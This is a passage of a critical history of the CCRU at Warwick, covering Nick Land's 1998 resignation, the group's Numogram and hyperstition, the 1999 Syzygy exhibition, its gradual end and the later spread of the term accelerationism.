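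But it is also a normal question to ask a doctoral student, and Fisher, who was angry, is our only source for it. Philosophers were not well placed to judge whether the neurology was right. Plant mentioned the need for outside examiners as a practical problem with her students' work. She said she would have liked to "sweep all that away", but it was not so easy. Both students still finished. Making the unit independent would not have solved the problem, since someone would still have had to mark the theses.

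### Land's year in charge

With Land as director, the group set out "to occupy the university". It tried to recruit postgraduates from mathematics and the sciences for what Land called a "diagrammatic study programme", which would combine science with philosophy. The members told Reynolds that the effort petered out "with no real engagement".

They do not say why, but the group was now looking for allies among the sort of people it had quarrelled with over Virtual Futures in 1996. Land had known such people before the unit existed. Kronic remembers Martyn Amos, who was interested in nanotechnology, and Michael Eardley, who worked between philosophy and computer science.

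The CCRU had more success with *Abstract Culture*, whose first swarm came out early in 1997, around the time Plant resigned. The CCRU's *Resume* dates the second to summer 1997 and the third to winter 1998, probably in time for the launch that March at Compendium, a bookshop in Camden, London. The three swarms comprised fifteen pamphlets, published in little more than a year.

One of them was "Pomophobia", an attack on postmodernism that Fisher co-wrote. The group disliked the postmodern idea that culture had reached the end of its history, and it detested deconstruction, Derrida's way of reading texts for their hidden tensions. Fisher told Reynolds that books have power because they can "plug into other machines outside themselves", and that deconstruction destroyed this power by treating everything as part of a text. Derrida would probably not have accepted this description. According to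 Eshun, members used to go to academic events to ridicule them, and got into "pitched battles with Derrideans". The department employed several Derrideans, so this is unlikely to have made the group popular there.

In October 1997 the group held its next conference, Virotechnics, at the Lighthouse media centre in Wolverhampton, 35 miles from the university. The *Resume* lists a performance there called "Chalk-Out". This is probably the piece the group later re-enacted for Reynolds, who sat between three cassette players. One played a loop of words like a spell, another played an American woman reading a prose poem in a deadpan voice, and the third played a human voice with the vowels removed, which sounded like insects clicking. Reynolds found it mesmerising even without the usual video.

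The department had scheduled a seminar for the same time, at which Land was to explain where the CCRU's research was going. Goodman told Reynolds that the department had arranged it hastily and that Land had to cancel it. The group went further and said that he effectively had to resign to attend Virotechnics. This can't be literally true, because he went to the conference and kept his job until the end of the academic year. Only the group has described the clash, so we don't know whether the department knew about the conference when it chose the date.

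The department had reason to ask for an explanation. In the readthis.wtf interview, Kronic describes a class Land taught in the period before he left, at ten in the morning in a campus bar. Land handed out diagrams of a computer keyboard with lines drawn between the initials of chapters in *A Thousand Plateaus*. Kronic admired his indifference to embarrassment but also found this period disturbing. When friends told Land they were worried about him, he replied with something like "the entity has something for me to do". The remark may have been partly in the spirit of the project, since the group had begun to speak of such entities as acting through people, but Kronic was still worried.

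### Research assessment and the resignation

Reynolds gives a more ordinary reason for the resignation. The department did not consider Land's writing to be philosophy and therefore did not count it in its research assessments, so Land "felt obliged to resign".

These assessments mattered because they could affect the department's funding. In the national Research Assessment Exercise, held in 1992, 1996 and 2001, panels of academics graded the publications each department submitted, and the government's funding bodies used the grades to distribute research money. A lecturer whose work did not fit a philosophy panel's idea of the subject could therefore cost the department income, however many students he attracted. Land's only book was published in 1992, too early for the 2001 round, and he had since moved steadily away from conventional academic writing.

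This is plausible, but Reynolds is the only source for it and does not say who told him. The next round was more than three years away when Land clashed with the department over the seminar, so he was in no immediate danger of missing a deadline, though the department could already see what it would have to submit.

Other accounts hint that Land had little choice. In *Editors' Introduction*, which opens *Fanged Noumena*, Mackay and Brassier (2011) wrote that he resigned his lectureship, but on the next page they put "retired" in inverted commas. They added that he had no academic ambition and "willingly paid the price for his provocations". Mackay, now Kronic, later said in the readthis.wtf interview that Land "left or lost his job", and did not claim to know how the situation had got so bad.

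Not everyone in the department was hostile to Land. Kronic remembers that he got on well with Keith Ansell-Pearson, another of the department's Deleuze scholars, and that the two planned a book called *Machinic Postmodernism* with someone from the business school. Land was also on good terms with Greg Hunt, a more analytic philosopher who worked on computation. The older continental philosophers were slightly condescending to Land and his students, and he was probably not keen on the paperwork.

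Land most likely resigned under pressure. There is no evidence that Warwick dismissed him. He told Reynolds that his programme "was really not acceptable" to the department and that the next phase was to take it outside the university, which suggests that he chose to leave, even if his alternatives were poor.

Mackay and Brassier date Land's resignation to 1998, as do the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, and the sociologist Roger Burrows, in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University. Burrows also has Land moving to China that year, which is too early. The exception is a biography from Incredible Machines, a conference that listed Land as a participant, which gives his years at Warwick as 1987 to 1999.

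Land's job ended in the summer or early autumn of 1998. Reynolds wrote that the resignation would take effect at the end of the academic year. He must have written the article in 1998, although his blog dates it to 1999, which would give the later date for Land's departure. The article describes the CCRU as "in its third year of existence", which began in October 1997, and mentions a London exhibition planned for "October of this year", which eventually opened in February 1999.

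### The rift with Plant

By the time Reynolds interviewed them, Plant and the group had fallen out. Plant said she could not go along with the group's turn to numerical mysticism, and disliked finding herself "in the role of the sensible, conservative one". She had also been uncomfortable as a guru. The number work became the group's focus mainly after she had left, so it better explains why she stayed away than why she resigned.

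The members seem to have resented Plant leaving so early. Eshun thought they emphasized working as a collective partly in response to a "harsh feeling of abandonment" by someone they admired and had planned to spend three or four years with. Several had followed her to Warwick, and her resignation also left them defending their theses to a department that had not chosen their subjects.

Eshun also contrasted their temperaments, describing Land as "hermetic" and wanting acolytes, and Plant as a "total communicator" who wanted to reach everybody. Plant moved back to Birmingham, where she helped run a jungle night called Kleptomania and made its video projections. She was working on a screenplay and a book about drugs, and told Reynolds that she could not imagine going back to academia.

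## Off campus, 1998 to about 2003

When Reynolds visited the CCRU in 1998, it was on the Parade, the main street of Leamington Spa, on the top floor above a branch of The Body Shop. The buzzer was marked "Central Computer". The members gave him many cups of tea and explained the diagrams on the walls. The unit's name was still on a door at Warwick, and Land was still in his last year as a lecturer, so for some months the group had rooms both on and off campus.

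Kronic, who had left by then, also dates the move to 1998 in the readthis.wtf interview. Kronic has heard that the group later took a house where the occultist Aleister Crowley once lived. This is possible, since Crowley came from Leamington, but the group enjoyed stories of this kind, which is a reason to doubt it.

The members carried on with their theses and their teaching, which they described to Reynolds as "lower-order intensity". They hoped to become an independent think tank that would sell pamphlets, CDs and books. Their newest recruit, Jessica Edwards, had been a professional dancer at raves and had no connection with Warwick. They also talked about moving to India, but ended up in London. Kronic says that by 1999 the people who had "more or less held together" were Fisher, Greenspan, Land, Livingston and Goodman, and credits the first three with most of the group's later writing.

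### Professor Barker and the diagrams

Land told Reynolds that the group wanted to replace "the fuzziness of discursive articulation", meaning ordinary philosophical prose, with diagrams and numbers. One chart on the wall combined the Tree of Life from Jewish mysticism with Lovecraft's monsters. Another matched the bones of the human spine to phases of prehistory, an idea from J. G. Ballard's novel *The Drowned World*.

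The newest diagram was a spiral with a scale running from nine down to one. The group said it was a gift from Professor Barker, a character modelled on Arthur Conan Doyle's Professor Challenger, whom Deleuze and Guattari had borrowed for *A Thousand Plateaus*. Land was "a bit reluctant to say 'imaginary'", because the group had learned far more from Barker than from real teachers. Barker's main doctrine, the "Geo-Cosmic Theory of Trauma", held that the same patterns recur at every scale, a claim Goodman had defended against Williamson.

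Kronic explains that the group treated such characters as if they existed, and that by doing so consistently "in some sense you summon them". An invented author also let several people write in one voice and try out an idea that none of them had to defend. *Writings 1997–2003* (Ccru, 2015), the group's collected texts, includes a review in which two more invented characters, Iris Carver and Linda Trent, doubt the existence of several contributors to the group's journal, among them Steve Goodman. But readers often cannot tell whether anybody believed the texts. Reynolds came away convinced that the members sincerely thought the spiral held something like the secret of the universe.

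The number work is easiest to follow in the group's main diagram, the Numogram. Coyne's *high energy superstition* (2020) quotes a description of it as having ten zones, numbered 0 to 9, which form five pairs that each add up to nine: 9 and 0, 8 and 1, 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 5 and 4. The group called a pair a "syzygy", an astronomical term for aligned bodies. Each pair sends a "current" to the zone found by subtracting its smaller number from its larger one.

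Eight minus one is seven, so the pair 8 and 1 leads to zone 7 and its partner, 2. Seven minus two is five, which leads to 5 and 4, and five minus four is one, which leads back to 8 and 1. These three pairs form a closed loop, while each of the other two pairs leads back to itself. The Ccru website has the track list of *Nomo*, a CD the group made in 1999. The first three titles, "surge", "hold" and "sink", carry the numbers of the three steps in the loop.

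The arithmetic is correct, but the pattern depends on writing numbers in base ten. In base eight, the digits would form four pairs adding up to seven, which would produce a different diagram. The Ccru partly answered this objection in a 2001 message to a French correspondent, reprinted in the *Writings*. It said that its system spreads "through decimal notation" and pointed to calendars and currencies as places where numbers already shape culture. That would explain how a base-ten pattern could influence people, but it isn't evidence that this one had done so.

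### Hyperstition and the millennium bug

"Hyperstition" was the group's word for a fiction that helps make itself real. The Ccru glossary gives four definitions: an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a "fictional quantity functional as a time-travelling device", a "coincidence intensifier" and a "call to the Old Ones", Lovecraft's buried gods. An article in the archive of the artists 0rphan Drift dates these definitions to a "Catacomic" of 1995. The group's own résumé dates the comic to 1999, which is more likely because the comic's title refers to an exhibition held that year.

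In remarks quoted by Avanessian and Hennig, Land later described hyperstition more plainly as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component" and as a science of self-fulfilling prophecies. The standard example of such a prophecy is a bank run. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The group's favourite example from fiction was Gibson's cyberspace, an invented place that people then began building.

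The most detailed example was Y2K, the millennium bug, which Greenspan also discussed in her thesis. "A Short Prehistory of Ccru" set it out a few months before 2000 began. In the 1950s programmers had agreed to record years with two digits, not expecting their programs to last until 2000, when computers would be unable to tell the new year from 1900. As the date came closer, people began to fear food shortages, market crashes and even nuclear war. Estimates of the cost had already "gone stratospheric". The group concluded that the bug had been a disaster for capitalism "even if not one computer malfunctions on New Year's Day", and described the hype and panic as "the event already happening".

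This is partly right, because a forecast can have large effects before anyone knows whether it is true. Money spent in 1998 could not be recovered, whatever happened in 2000. The fear could also reinforce itself, since other organisations could take each announcement of an expensive repair programme as a sign that the danger was serious. The group noted that an airline that had fixed its own computers would still depend on organisations that might not have fixed theirs, so even careful managers had reason to worry.

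But the bug was also a real technical fault, as the group's own account shows. An engineer who found that a payroll program would miscalculate everyone's age in January had good reason to fix it, whether or not there was a panic. To show that hype had caused the spending, the group needed to separate the cost of necessary repairs from spending driven by exaggerated fear, and it did not try to.

The prophecy of collapse also tended to defeat itself through negative feedback. The more people believed it, the more they spent on repairing systems, and the less likely a collapse became. Nothing had to travel back in time, since people in 1999 were acting on a forecast they already had.

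The group also used the bug against postmodernists. It asked how two digits could threaten a disaster if signs are arbitrary. But a sign is arbitrary only in that a different one could have done the same job. Programmers could have used four digits, and once their machines relied on two, the choice had consequences. The group's history is also doubtful, since it blamed the convention on ARPANET, the military forerunner of the internet, which did not start until 1969, when programmers were already using two digits.

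The members clearly enjoyed the idea that computers had secretly begun a new calendar with 1900 as year zero, and they dated the unit's founding to "K0 +95".

### *Syzygy*

The group's largest public event after Warwick was *Syzygy*, a five-week show at Beaconsfield, a gallery in Vauxhall, south London, from 26 February to 28 March 1999. According to the *Syzygy* page in the archive of the artists 0rphan Drift, the Arts Council of England funded the show. Kronic thinks this was the only time anyone paid the CCRU to do something.

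The CCRU and Orphan Drift designed an alternative calendar for the millennium, in which five "avatars", or demons, each presided over a three-day weekend of events. Orphan Drift made the installation and the videos, while the CCRU ran workshops on the calendar and commissioned live sound from Eshun and Goodman. In a review for *Mute*, a magazine about digital culture, Jim Flint wrote that one avatar, Katak, grew out of a conflict between electricity and sunlight and stood for sacrifice and fanaticism, while another, Xes, came from the world of pure surface that a camera shows. Pages from Land's notebook hung on the walls at poster size.

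The group made *Nomo* for the show. Greenspan's and Livingston's voices are the most prominent, with Land's heard in places. Kronic describes a pulse at jungle speed from which drumbeats only occasionally emerge. Unlike "Swarmachines", *Nomo* had no lecture over the music.

The accompanying publication was *Digital Hyperstition*, a special issue of *Abstract Culture* devoted to the number system and its demons. The group launched it that September as the journal's fourth swarm, again at Compendium in Camden. It also announced that a company called Abstract Machines had bought the issue's main ideas for a computer game. The group may have invented this too, although its online archive includes a script for the game.

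Kronic, who had found a job and lost touch with the project, went to *Syzygy* as a visitor and was not convinced by it. Kronic remembered the CCRU as a small group of people making things together, but at the show visitors wandered around a white room, politely puzzled. Kronic recalled that the show "happened at the time when things were falling apart", or helped to cause it, and was very stressful for everyone involved. Kronic was no longer a member and does not say who quarrelled or why. The strain is believable, but the group continued after the show.

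### What came afterwards

That October the group performed "Y2K Positive" at a festival in Graz, Austria. The CCRU résumé then lists "Split Second Timing" in Rotterdam in November 2000 and "Speed Tribe" at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London in March 2001. The last event listed is "Channel Zero", in Toronto on 13 and 14 October 2001. The group described it elsewhere as an "end times webcast from the black snow cult".

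From April 2000 the group also wrote a column for *Mute* called "Cyberhype". The Ccru archive page lists eight columns, in issues 17 to 24, on subjects such as the dot-com boom, Chinese markets and nanotechnology. The page doesn't date them, but *Mute* had reviewed *Syzygy* in issue 13, about a year before the first column, which suggests roughly four issues a year. If that rate held, the last column appeared around the beginning of 2002.

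### The end date

The year 2003 is accepted as the unit's end date largely because of the title *Writings 1997–2003*. The book's foreword does not explain the dates, and says that the editors made no consistent attempt to arrange the texts chronologically. Since the group began in 1995, the dates evidently refer to the texts rather than to the group's lifespan. A review on Triple Ampersand also remarked that the years do not match other accounts of the unit's activity.

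The best independent evidence of activity after Toronto is "Who's Pulling Your Strings?", a spoof in which a woman called Justine Morrison claims that the CCRU brainwashed her into murdering Bill Gates. Its dates, in November and December 2002, are part of the fiction, but it also makes fun of a real advertising campaign for Microsoft's internet service MSN 8, which featured a man dressed as a butterfly. MSN 8 went on sale in October 2002. The group adds that "MSN8" and "CCRU" both come to 81, which is correct if A counts as 10, B as 11 and so on. Someone was therefore still writing under the CCRU name in late 2002 or soon afterwards. According to the archive page, the piece came out in 2003 in a book called *Frozen Tears*.

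The other evidence for 2003 is weaker. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science* cites a copy of the group's glossary that the Internet Archive saved on 4 February 2003. The copy shows the website was online, but the foreword to the *Writings* says nobody in the old circle really knew who was keeping it going.

New publications continued for a while after that. On 7 May 2004, in a post on his blog k-punk titled *New Burroughs Book* (k-punk 2004), Fisher announced a collection of essays on Burroughs with "a contribution from Ccru". The contribution was "Lemurian Time War", which could have been written well before the book appeared. More recently, Urbanomic announced *CCRU Recursed 2005–1995* (2026), a collection of rediscovered material that would include pieces of "abandoned unprojects". Its title suggests that some of the material dates from as late as 2005. The group's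 last recorded public events were in 2001, and its writing tailed off over the next few years.

Fisher was one of the people best placed to say when the CCRU ended, but he declined to give a date. *They Can Be Different in the Future Too* (Wilson, 2017) reprints a 2010 interview in which he was asked whether the group still existed. He answered that it was "never formally disbanded but then again it was never formally constituted". It had no constitution or membership list to dissolve. Fisher was not claiming that the CCRU was still active, and he went on to explain why he had moved on.

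By 2003 Fisher was teaching philosophy at a college in Kent and had started his blog as a way back into writing after his doctorate. He said that British electronic culture had slowed down and no longer seemed to fit the CCRU's wild predictions. He also preferred now to explain things to readers rather than bombard them with jargon. Working in the public sector changed his politics, because the market reforms he saw there increased the bureaucracy that the CCRU's theory had led him to expect markets to eliminate.

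Land's health may also have contributed to the group's end, given the mental collapse that Adam Jones mentions. But the group performed in public for two and a half years after *Syzygy*, and Fisher did not mention a breakdown when he explained his own departure, so the collapse is better treated as one possible cause than as the event that ended the group.

### "Accelerationism" and the collected editions

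Many readers now come to the CCRU through the word "accelerationism", which came from one of its critics. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, credits the British theorist Benjamin Noys with naming accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Noys used the word for the belief that the way out of capitalism is to push it further and faster. He traced this belief to French philosophy of the 1970s, and called the version Land and the CCRU developed in the 1990s "Deleuzian Thatcherism". In the 2010 interview, Fisher credited the word to a younger writer, Alex Williams. Noys has the better claim, but the early arguments took place mostly on blogs, and Fisher may have first seen the word in Williams's writing.

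Land's essays were hard to find until Urbanomic, Kronic's publishing house, released *Fanged Noumena* in 2011. Kronic told Jiménez de Cisneros in *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)* that their availability had probably helped a new accelerationism emerge. This is plausible for what followed, but Noys had already published the name in 2010.

In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek wrote a manifesto for a left-wing version of accelerationism. They wanted to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built and use them for common ends. Williams also borrowed the idea of hyperstition, as a way for the left to create visions of the future that people would work towards. O'Sullivan points out that Williams left out the call to the Old Ones. Little is lost, since the self-fulfilling part of the idea works without them.

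*#Accelerate* (2014), edited by Kronic and Armen Avanessian, then placed the CCRU in a history of accelerationism that began with Marx. Kronic said the book was meant to show where accelerationists disagreed as well as what they shared. The group's own *Writings* followed in 2015, after its website had apparently disappeared for good. The anonymous editors kept what they called the texts' "factual errors" and "conceptual absurdities", and declined to say who had written what.

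Ten years later, Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, judged that the movement had largely exhausted itself, especially on the left. He thought it had been right to criticise the left's fear of technology, but had mostly replaced fear with enthusiasm and had not asked who controls the machines. He found the word still used by some far-right attackers, for violence intended to speed up social conflict, and in the technology industry, where supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, want to develop artificial intelligence without regulation.

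Noys, a critic from the start, concluded that right-wing accelerationism had lasted best. One of his two examples is the attackers, but he says ideology works more like a label or a meme for them, and nothing he cites shows that they took their ideas from the CCRU. His other example, e/acc, has a closer link to the group, because Noys says its supporters borrowed ideas from Land.
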